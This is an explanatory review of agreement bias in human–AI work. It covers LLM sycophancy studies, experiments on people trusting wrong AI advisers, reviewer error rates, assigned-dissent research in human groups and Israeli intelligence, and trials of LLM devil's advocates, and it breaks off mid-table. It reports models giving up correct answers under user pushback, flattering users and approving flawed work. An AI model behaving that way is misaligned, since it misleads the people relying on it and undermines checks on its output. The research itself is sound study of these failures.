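# Structural safeguards against agreement bias in work shared between people and AI

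## What is agreement bias, and how is it measured?

Agreement bias is the tendency of a person or a model to accept a claim or piece of work more often than its quality warrants. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) now draft reports, write code and give advice, and a person, or sometimes another model, has to decide whether each result is good enough to use. If that decision is biased towards yes, work that contains mistakes gets approved.

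Agreement bias consists of approvals that the quality of the work does not justify. Agreement itself is harmless. Much of what a competent assistant produces is right, and a person who rejected all of it would lose the benefit of having the assistant.

### Where unwarranted agreement enters

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses the view of a user, or of another agent, at the expense of accuracy. In a typical case, a user asks an arithmetic question, receives the correct answer, and replies that they think it is a different number. The model then replaces its correct answer with the user's wrong one.

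The user may in turn accept what the model produces. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six case citations that an LLM had made up. The paper treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. Someone who distrusts an assistant may still use its answer because a deadline is close.

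Agreement bias can also arise when one model checks another model's work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check model-written comments on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Some of the comments were plainly bad, and a few referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. Most of the 14 models caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments.

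These failures can build on one another. For example, a manager suggests a wrong explanation for falling sales, an assistant writes it up persuasively, and a second model approves the write-up. The manager then takes the approval as independent confirmation, even though the explanation was the manager's own.

### Why models agree with their users

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. They have the model predict the next word across a vast body of text (pre-training), then show it examples of good replies to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and then adjust it towards the replies that human raters prefer (preference training). The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters reward agreement in the last stage, so training makes the model more likely to agree. The best-known support for this explanation is a 2023 study of five assistants by Sharma and colleagues. As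 *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, they looked for replies that matched users' views, gave way to users' factual claims or copied users' mistakes. They found such replies widely, and also found that people, and the models that developers train to predict people's ratings, often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply.

Preference training now looks like only part of the explanation for agreement bias. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, using copies that the developers had published from each stage of training. They ran the same three tests on every copy, measuring whether a model abandons a right answer under pushback, echoes a user's stated opinions, and flatters people who ask for personal advice. After fine-tuning but before any preference training, each model already scored at least 92% of its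 score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Human approval may still be part of the cause. The three models are far smaller than commercial ones. Yang and colleagues also concede that raters' tastes may have influenced the models indirectly, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning examples. In the preference data, the replies that raters chose leaned further towards sycophancy than the replies they rejected, at least on a measure the researchers derived from the models' internal activity.

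In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also question whether sycophancy is about winning approval. They gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the source of the claim. A claim from an expert or a lookup tool swayed the models more than the same claim from the user. In another version, it made little difference whether they told the model that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. They interpret sycophancy as a useful process carried too far: a model should revise its answers when it receives new information, but it gives too much weight to the user's bare assertion.

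### How sycophantic current models are

In a recent measurement from the same work, when a user suggested an answer that differed from the model's own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. These percentages mix sycophancy with sensible correction, because on half of the questions the model's own answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. A model that resists all suggestions will score well on a test of sycophancy, so Opus 5's lower rate of agreement with users doesn't by itself show better judgment.

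Anthropic, which makes both models, describes sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Even if that is true, Sonnet 5 may still give way to users often, because a comparison with an older model doesn't show how often the newer one does.

In personal matters, agreement tends to be partial rather than outright. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tests seven somewhat older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers compared each model's independent verdict with its reply to the poster. Even Claude, the steadiest of the seven, moved from "wrong" to "not wrong" in 27.7% of cases. It hardly ever agreed with the poster outright (0.3%) and mostly agreed in part.

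Models show a related pattern when giving business advice, where they agree with what the request assumes. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish causation. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models pointed out this gap in 92% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical advice on the same statistics, they did so in 7% to 18%. A drop this large is hard to attribute to chance, but the study has a single author and only six scenarios, all about companies adopting AI, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other subjects.

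No single number measures how sycophantic a model is. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the finished version of SmolLM3, one of the small models they tested, scored 43% for abandoning correct answers and 92% for echoing opinions. A claim that a model is or is not sycophantic therefore needs to include the name of the test.

### Why people go along with a bad assistant

In four experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) found that people working with an unreliable assistant changed their behaviour in response to its errors only when somebody told them the right answers.

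Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were in each answer. The questions were hard, and the students in the first experiment got about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed"), or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer.

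The first experiment included 123 students after exclusions and used GPT-4.5 as the adviser. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, which they had felt unsure about, the helpful model persuaded 95% of them, the mixed model 80% and the unhelpful model 61%. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the unhelpful model was about as persuasive as the helpful one even after four wrong answers in a row.

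The third experiment kept 420 students, assigned them at random to receive feedback or not, and made persuasion harder. The final question was the one on which the student had been most confidently correct, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students held a conversation. Others saw only a one-line message naming the assistant's answer. Among those who conversed:

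| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the right answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Student did not learn them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, but the difference in the top row is not. The assistant was wrong in every one of those final conversations, and two thirds of the students whose assistant had a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. People usually read the top row as good news about feedback, because students who were told the truth learned to discount a bad adviser. But feedback also accurately taught students with a good adviser that it was reliable. That left them, like anyone who works with a mostly good AI system, poorly prepared for the time it was wrong.

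Conversation made the assistant much more persuasive. Across all conditions, it persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it, compared with 17% of those who saw the one-line message.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited adults online, kept 386, and had some of them play the adviser. The AI adviser was GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the adviser's track record was either helpful or mixed. Across all conversations, including those in which the two sides agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations that began in disagreement, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for humans. On the final question, the AI's figure rose to 90% after a helpful record but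 was only 55% after a mixed one, so evidence of failure changed reliance on the AI the most. For human advisers, the corresponding figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be noise.

The researchers also used a model to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features of the advisers' writing, such as appeals to authority, use of mathematics and flattery. Flattery was the best predictor of whether an AI adviser persuaded the participant. When an adviser's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so some other trait of those conversations could explain the correlation. If flattery does cause persuasion, sycophancy and overreliance reinforce each other, because users are more likely to believe a model that flatters them.

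In results relevant to choosing reviewers, students who described themselves as knowledgeable in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, while those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. Participants' stated views of the adviser also did not determine whether they followed it. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its final answer.

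These experiments show how far reliance can go in unfavourable conditions, so their percentages are not estimates of rates in ordinary office work. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. The advisers were instructed to argue for wrong answers, whereas a real assistant errs by accident and may argue less single-mindedly. The participants who received no feedback were all students at one American university. The central result nonetheless appeared twice, the second time under random assignment. The condition it depends on is also common, since people ask assistants about things they do not know and often find out late, or never, whether the answer was right.

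### Counting both kinds of error

Testing whether an arrangement reduces agreement bias requires two measurements. Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts, 20 of them with a serious flaw, and a reviewer approves or objects to each one. The catch rate is the share of the 20 flawed drafts that the reviewer objects to, and the false-objection rate is the share of the 80 sound drafts that the reviewer objects to.

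If the catch rate is 50% and the false-objection rate is 10%, the reviewer stops ten of the 20 flawed drafts and approves the other ten. The reviewer also challenges eight of the 80 sound drafts and approves the other 72. If the reviewer is a person, approving the ten flawed drafts is overreliance, and challenging the eight sound ones is underreliance.

The reviewer's overall accuracy, the share of drafts given the right verdict, is 82% (ten flawed drafts stopped plus 72 sound ones approved). That figure is not enough on its own, because many other reviewers score about the same.

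| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Flawed drafts that pass | Sound drafts challenged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Seldom objects | 10% | 0% | 18 | 0 | 82% |
| The reviewer above | 50% | 10% | 10 | 8 | 82% |
| Objects readily | 90% | 20% | 2 | 16 | 82% |

Everyone in this table has nearly the same accuracy as someone who approves drafts without reading them. A hospital and a marketing department would want very different people from the table, but they couldn't use accuracy to choose.

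Accuracy becomes a less useful measure of agreement bias as flaws become rarer. In the data of Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a checker that approved every comment would have been right 92.5% of the time. A checker that recognised 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones, roughly the pattern they report, would have scored lower, at about 91%, despite being the only one of the two to catch any invalid comments.

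Overall agreement, meaning how often the reviewer sides with the author, is also a poor measure of agreement bias. The reviewer in the example approves 82 drafts out of 100. A reviewer who objected to 18 drafts at random would have the same approval rate, but on average would stop only three or four of the flawed drafts and would challenge 14 or 15 sound ones. A high approval rate may mean that the reviewer is lax or that the drafts are good. A low rate may mean that the reviewer is vigilant or merely contrary, which is why Opus 5's resistance to its users is hard to interpret.

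How often an objection is correct depends on the share of drafts that are flawed, as well as on the two rates. When 20 of 100 drafts are flawed, ten of the reviewer's 18 objections are correct. Suppose the author improves and only five drafts in 100 are flawed, while the reviewer stays the same. The reviewer now catches two or three flaws and challenges nine or ten sound drafts, so roughly four objections in five are mistaken. People may then reasonably start to ignore the reviewer's objections.

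Any proposed safeguard should be reported with both the catch rate and the false-objection rate, measured with and without the safeguard. If a new rule raises the catch rate from 50% to 70% and the false-objection rate from 10% to 25%, it stops four more of every 20 flawed drafts and challenges 12 more of every 80 sound ones. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how much harm a missed flaw does, how much time and money a needless challenge takes, and whether the author resists objections that are wrong.

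### What makes a safeguard structural

Developers can try to reduce agreement bias by retraining the model, users by asking it to be more critical, and organisations by changing how the work is arranged. The term "structural safeguard" refers to the last of these approaches. A structural safeguard is a rule about who does what, in what order, with what information and with what authority.

Okumura's study shows why it matters whether a check is built into the work or depends on someone asking for it. After the models had given their overconfident advice, he sent one follow-up line asking them to reconsider the judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, and caution returned in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently produce the right warning, but somebody had to ask for it, and a manager who likes the advice has little reason to. Okumura suggests giving the proposal to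 one AI agent and the causal check to another. He did not test this arrangement, but it is structural because the check would happen whether or not anybody felt doubtful.

The main kinds of structural safeguard differ in which part of the working arrangement they control. A separate reviewer changes who checks the work. Assigned dissent, or playing devil's advocate, gives a person or model the job of arguing against a position whatever they believe. Required questions or objections make the user or reviewer raise one before going on. Judging before seeing the answer changes the order of the steps and the information available, because the reviewer commits to a view while the author's is still hidden. Staged approval controls authority by holding work at each step until a named person or system releases it.

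## Does assigned dissent improve decisions in human groups?

In the late sixteenth century, Pope Sixtus V created the office popularly called the devil's advocate, whose holder documented every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. Management researchers have tested secular versions since the 1970s, and most AI versions borrow from their work. Their experiments mostly found that groups produce better plans when some members are assigned to criticise them. Psychologists later found that a person who really disagrees improves a group's thinking more than someone assigned to disagree.

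### How the procedures work

Suppose four managers must decide whether their company should open a second factory.

In devil's advocacy, the four split into two pairs. The first pair writes a recommendation and lists the facts and assumptions behind it, such as "demand will keep growing". The second pair looks for everything wrong with the document and explains why the company should not adopt the recommendation. The critics don't have to suggest anything better. The first pair then revises the recommendation and returns it for more criticism, and they repeat this until both pairs can accept it.

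Dialectical inquiry begins the same way, but the second pair reverses the main assumptions ("demand will level off") and works out a rival plan that would make sense if the reversed assumptions were true, perhaps renting extra capacity for two years. The pairs argue for their plans, agree on which assumptions survived the debate, and write a joint recommendation based on those. Cosier, an early researcher in the field, called this second plan the fundamental difference between the two methods and suggested that groups might get the same benefit without it.

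In the consensus method, all four managers discuss the question together, with no special roles. They are supposed to give reasons, listen to one another, and avoid both voting and giving in merely to keep the peace. This makes consensus a fairly demanding baseline. In many real meetings people give in to keep the peace, so an assigned critic might help more there than in the experiments.

### Assigned criticism against no criticism

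Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in laboratory groups that made strategic business decisions. Groups using either of the first two methods made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept the group's decision. A manager who needs the team to carry out the plan may care about these attitudes as much as about the plan's quality.

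A group can look good simply because it has one strong member. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, therefore compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups using either of the conflict methods did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups, which discussed the problem without an assigned critic, did not.

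In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers over repeated decisions. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again outperformed consensus. The result therefore extends to people who plan for a living, not just students in a laboratory, who have little experience of strategy and no stake in the outcome.

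These comparisons leave some doubt about what caused the improvement. A group that uses devil's advocacy gets a critic, but it also has to write down its assumptions and revise its plan at least once. A consensus group may do neither. Some of the improvement could come from the writing and revision, in which case an organisation could get that part without asking anybody to disagree.

The other main line of research used a weaker baseline, the "expert" approach, in which decision makers work from an analysis and a proposal by staff specialists. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), for example, participants devised strategies for a company described in a case. Some received only the expert's material, and others also received a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical treatment, either on paper or on videotape.

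Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the results of earlier experiments on assigned dissent. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise describe both methods as improving on the expert approach. The finding is encouraging for anyone designing a review step, but the comparison is with a proposal that nobody has criticised. Some of the evidence also comes from people who read or watched a critique rather than facing a colleague assigned to dissent.

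Researchers have not settled which conflict method is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. In a business simulation with final-year students and experienced managers, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either of the other methods. Participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier experiments.

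Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers set up the methods. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and they questioned whether earlier experiments had represented either method properly. Because the evidence is so mixed, groups can choose between the methods on practical grounds. Dialectical inquiry requires someone to prepare a second plan, which is worth having if the group may need an alternative.

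None of these experiments measured a catch rate or a false-objection rate. Rating business plans is a reasonable way to study strategy, which seldom has a single right answer, but a group could produce better plans on average and still waste hours on bad objections.

### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

The best-known objection to assigned dissent comes from the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, who tested whether people respond differently to the same argument when they know the speaker is playing a role.

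*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the researchers' first comparison of real and assigned dissent. Participants decided on compensation in a case, and each learned from a first ballot that two other people shared their preference for a low amount. A fourth person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. When B dissented, some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments in advance, and the dissenting B made the same arguments in both versions.

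After the deliberation, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. Participants who faced a devil's advocate mainly produced thoughts that supported their original view. Authentic dissent prompted more thinking in other directions.

That left open whether the trouble was uncertainty about what the devil's advocate really believed. In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) used three versions of the role. Participants knew that the advocate personally held the assigned position, knew that the advocate held a different one, or did not know what the advocate believed. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. The authentic dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

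In the first version, the advocate believed the argument and everybody knew it, yet the assignment still seems to have weakened the effect. If that holds generally, an organisation can't solve the problem by giving the role to someone who has doubts. It would do better to let that person object in their own name.

Popular accounts tend to go further than this. Varol (2018) writes that devil's advocacy "doesn't work", because groups with an appointed advocate show little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. But a group might also want a critic to find errors, and an advocate who inspires no new ideas may still notice a mistake in the budget.

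Assigned dissent looks more useful in experiments on how groups search for information. After reaching a provisional decision, groups tend to seek out material that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this bias with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They asked people which option they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Separately, they varied whether the group used devil's advocacy. Genuine disagreement protected against one-sided searching more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

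Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found a similar ranking when they reviewed their experiments on groups of two to seven people. Contrived dissent reduced the groups' bias towards information that supported their views, and genuine dissent reduced it further.

These results are compatible with the older management research, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a colleague who disagrees. If somebody on the staff already doubts the plan, the evidence favours including that person in the meeting. The 2002 experiment suggests that asking people what they think beforehand is a simple way to find them. If everyone agrees, an assigned critic may be the best substitute for authentic dissent.

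### Why role-played dissent may be weaker

One explanation is that listeners discount dissent when they know it was assigned. They don't have to wonder why an intelligent colleague disagrees, because they know someone asked her to. Nemeth's first experiment tests this fairly directly, since the arguments were the same and only the participants' beliefs about B differed. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a person can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so a single challenger can free others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. If the group knows the challenger is only playing a role, the majority is still unanimous.

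People may also argue badly for views they don't hold. They may stop arguing at the first reasonable reply, or choose objections that won't offend anyone. This cannot explain Nemeth's first result, because both dissenters used the same scripted words. In live groups, however, advocates have to find their own arguments, so a difference in outcomes could reflect weak arguing, discounting or both.

Most worryingly, listening to a devil's advocate may make a group surer of a bad decision, because the group feels it has tested its plan. Many of the thoughts that Nemeth's participants listed defended the initial view, which points in this direction. In separate experiments by Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000), the more members of a group had favoured the same option beforehand, the more the group preferred information supporting it. Higher commitment and confidence accounted for the effect.

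But listing defensive thoughts doesn't mean that a group will make a worse decision. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that role-played dissent made groups' search for information somewhat more balanced. If it regularly entrenched groups in their first view, their search should have become more one-sided. So the evidence that assigned dissent helps less than genuine dissent is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

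### The "tenth man" in Israeli intelligence

Advocates of assigned dissent often cite a rule that Israel is said to have adopted after the war of October 1973, when its military intelligence failed to warn of an attack by Egypt and Syria. As Kaplan tells it in *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, if nine people in a room of ten agree, the tenth has to disagree and point out the flaws in their decision.

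The documented arrangement is a department, the Revision Department of military intelligence. Haugen (2017) quotes a passage from Kaplan's own book that uses "Tenth Man" as another name for this department and says analysts also gained the option of writing "different opinion" memos. The fullest account is a 2023 Hebrew history of the department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. Kobi Michael's review of that history, *Intelligence Supervision* (INSS, 2024), describes a permanent body with its own head that has gone through four main periods and several reorganisations in five decades. The review mentions no duty on the last person in a meeting to object.

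The department is also not meant to contradict everything. The historians list devil's advocacy as one of four approaches it can take, alongside peer review, alternative thinking and what they call the shadow approach. They object to the label "devil's advocate" for the department as a whole and prefer "red team", a term for a group that tests its own side's plans by attacking them.

The department has been right on some important occasions. In 2006, the Lebanese group Hezbollah hit an Israeli naval vessel with a missile, killing four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a missile. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed it did.

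In September 2023, the head of the department challenged the prevailing view that Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, did not want a fight. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that he did so four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at two internal discussions, but the assessment did not change. The account rests on a letter he wrote in December, after events had proved him right, but he said the notes went to all the senior decision makers, so others could check it.

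A few correct warnings don't show how well the arrangement works unless we also know how often its objections were wrong. The historians instead define the department's success as making analysts compete over interpretations, whatever later events show. Their verdict is favourable, but the head of military intelligence wrote their book's introduction and gave them an award.

### What the role costs the people who do it

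According to the same history, the department's job of unsettling analysts damages its working relations with them over time, and some personal ones. Analysts may stop involving the critics in discussions, which leaves the critics less informed and easier to dismiss. The historians recommend keeping some of the confrontation but adding more dialogue, so that analysts feel helped rather than attacked.

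An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, by a former deputy foreign minister, blames the department's structure. The department answers to the head of military intelligence, whose assessments it criticises and on whom its officers' promotion depends. It also stayed small while the agencies collecting information grew, so its staff had to rely mostly on summaries written by the analysts they were supposed to challenge. The author is arguing for a new national oversight body and has reason to stress the old one's defects. Still, relying on summaries would weaken any review, because a critic who sees only the finished summary can't easily notice what its writer left out.

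American intelligence officials considered a similar arrangement after the same war but never adopted it. Marchio (2023) describes the attempt in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. In October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the agencies needed an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. By January, Daniel Graham, a deputy, had tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the role was most useful for estimates that passed unanimously year after year, and he proposed printing the advocate's case as an annex that readers would know was artificial.

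His staff then interviewed current and former managers, most of whom opposed a formal system. Many instead wanted analysts and their supervisors to question one another at every stage. Some objected that everyone would know the advocate was acting, a concern later raised in psychological research. They expected this to push the advocate towards extreme positions, whereas psychologists have worried about weak ones. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting assessment that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

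A few managers would accept an advocate where being wrong would have very serious consequences for the country. The staff's proposal, finished in November 1974, set out a range of options and noted that the ones managers were most willing to accept were generally the least likely to have any real impact.

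## Does an AI devil's advocate stop people accepting wrong advice?

The work of the critics in Israel's Revision Department strains their relations with colleagues. A language model can object to every plan because it has no working relationships or career to damage, so several research groups have tried using one as a devil's advocate. Only one of the experiments described here measured how often people accepted wrong advice from an AI system, and it found no reliable reduction.

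### What a model can fix about the role

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the case for using a model as devil's advocate. People in that role may argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry that the group will stop accepting them. The researchers suggest that a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting anyone in that position.

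Using a model removes the social risk, but it doesn't seem to make the dissent genuine. The model argues against a position because it was prompted to, and a different prompt would have made it argue the other side. In Nemeth's first experiment, the same words led to less open-minded thinking when participants knew that the speaker was playing a role. People who work with an AI devil's advocate usually know that it is playing a role too. Chiang and colleagues, for example, told participants that one would join the discussion and displayed a red skull next to its messages.

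Even if listeners discounted AI devil's advocates, it was reasonable to hope that they would argue better than reluctant people, because a program can produce a new objection to every message.

### The first controlled test

Chiang and colleagues recruited 350 people online to work in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The profiles came from COMPAS, a public dataset of real defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had reoffended. Participants read a defendant's age, race, criminal history and latest charge, and each made a prediction alone. They then saw the prediction of an AI adviser called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and gave their final answers. The majority's answer counted as the group's, and each member earned a 40-cent bonus when it was right.

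RiskComp was a conventional statistical model that the researchers had deliberately made worse by removing from its training data all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. In testing, it was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the kind of defendant they had removed.

Participants had little chance of noticing. They first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes, but every Black defendant in the practice round had a long record, and RiskComp got six of the eight cases right. In the real round, two of every eight cases involved a kind of defendant they hadn't seen in practice. RiskComp would have been wrong about three or four of the eight, judging by its accuracy on the pools from which the researchers drew the cases. The groups had learned from accurate feedback to trust RiskComp just before it got worse, much like the students in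 Jones and colleagues' experiments whose assistant began with a perfect record.

The advocate ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations behind current ones. Depending on the group, it argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either took part throughout the discussion or opened it with three short criticisms and said nothing more. This made four versions of the advocate, and a fifth set of groups had none.

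The interactive version had to decide when to speak, which is harder in a group chat than in a conversation with one person. After every message from a participant, it went through up to three steps:

1. It classified the message as an analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. It continued only if the message was an analysis.
2. It checked whether the participant's view matched the position it was supposed to oppose. If the two differed, it stayed silent.
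3. If they matched, it read the discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences challenging the participant's reasoning.

Suppose RiskComp predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the advocate's job is to oppose RiskComp. The advocate doesn't reply when a participant asks, "What does everyone think?" It also doesn't reply to "He's 50 and has one old conviction, so I'd say no", because that participant already disagrees with RiskComp. If a participant agrees with RiskComp and says, "Six priors, he'll be back", the advocate challenges them.

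The advocate never assessed whether RiskComp was right. It was instructed to oppose every prediction, which for a reviewer would mean a catch rate and a false-objection rate of 100%. Any benefit had to come from the people in the group working out which objections deserved attention.

### What the objections changed

Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard units (p = 0.047). A group's score in these units is the difference between its result on a case and the average for all groups that worked on that case, divided by how much those groups varied. For answers that are either right or wrong, the gain is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight.

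The evidence for even this gain is thin. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269, so it only just excludes no effect. The researchers also compared four kinds of advocate with the control groups on three outcomes. If none of the advocates had any effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be nearly 50%. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is rough, but a single result with a p-value of 0.047 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

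When RiskComp was wrong, none of the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed it. The interactive advocates seemed to do better than the ones that spoke once, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.063). That comparison also leaves out groups without an advocate, so it can't show that having one helps.

A group can also become more accurate by accepting more right advice, which doesn't reduce overreliance. The advocate that spoke once against RiskComp may have had that effect. Groups that had it followed RiskComp's *correct* predictions slightly more often than groups without an advocate (p = 0.062). If that effect is real, a critic assigned to argue against the adviser mainly helped people accept its good advice. That would be useful, but a hospital that wanted to stop doctors from accepting wrong diagnoses would need a different safeguard.

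The experiment may have missed a real effect on overreliance because each group saw only three or four wrong predictions and no condition had more than 28 groups. The accuracy gain came mainly from familiar kinds of defendants. On the unfamiliar kind, where RiskComp was least accurate, the interactive advocates appeared to reduce acceptance of its errors, but not reliably.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate had too little information to help with those cases, because they had given it RiskComp's prediction but nothing about how they had trained RiskComp. One advocate did raise the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but nobody in the chat had the information to answer it. As a partial remedy, *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes giving the advocate the output of tools that explain an AI system's predictions, so that it can challenge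 the explanation as well as the prediction. The paper acknowledges that the same output may support several conflicting interpretations.

Opposing the majority did little to improve the groups' accuracy. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 wasn't persuasive enough to change a majority's mind, or that its challenges made people less confident and less willing to talk. The task's design may also have contributed, because it allowed only two answers. Whenever the majority disagreed with RiskComp, an advocate opposing the majority was arguing for RiskComp. An organisation worried about bad AI advice would want to avoid this setup.

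### Better decisions, worse impressions

Groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp gave the most accurate answers, but their members rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of the five conditions. They also rated the information they got from one another as less useful, at 3.82 compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate.

These groups had argued more than the others. Their chats were about 200 words longer than those of groups without an advocate, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant debate caused some discomfort. The advocate also irritated people when it repeated itself or kept asking about facts that the profiles didn't contain, and one participant proposed that the group "let the devil dance by its own".

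Schweiger and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 1986. Their consensus groups were happier but made worse recommendations. A company that chose among Chiang's advocates by surveying its staff might well have dropped the only one with evidence in its favour. Favourable ratings are equally weak evidence that an advocate improves decisions, which is a problem for studies that measure little else.

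### Speaking up against senior colleagues

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied people who disagree with a group but are afraid to say so. They split 96 Korean participants into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and the junior reasons to prefer the bold one. They also told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing seemed to put the junior's bonus at risk.

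Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a system built on GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also write to the system privately. The system then reworded the junior's point and posted it as its own, mixed in with its usual counterarguments. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors could not tell that some of the messages came from a colleague.

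The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer, but it did the opposite:

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

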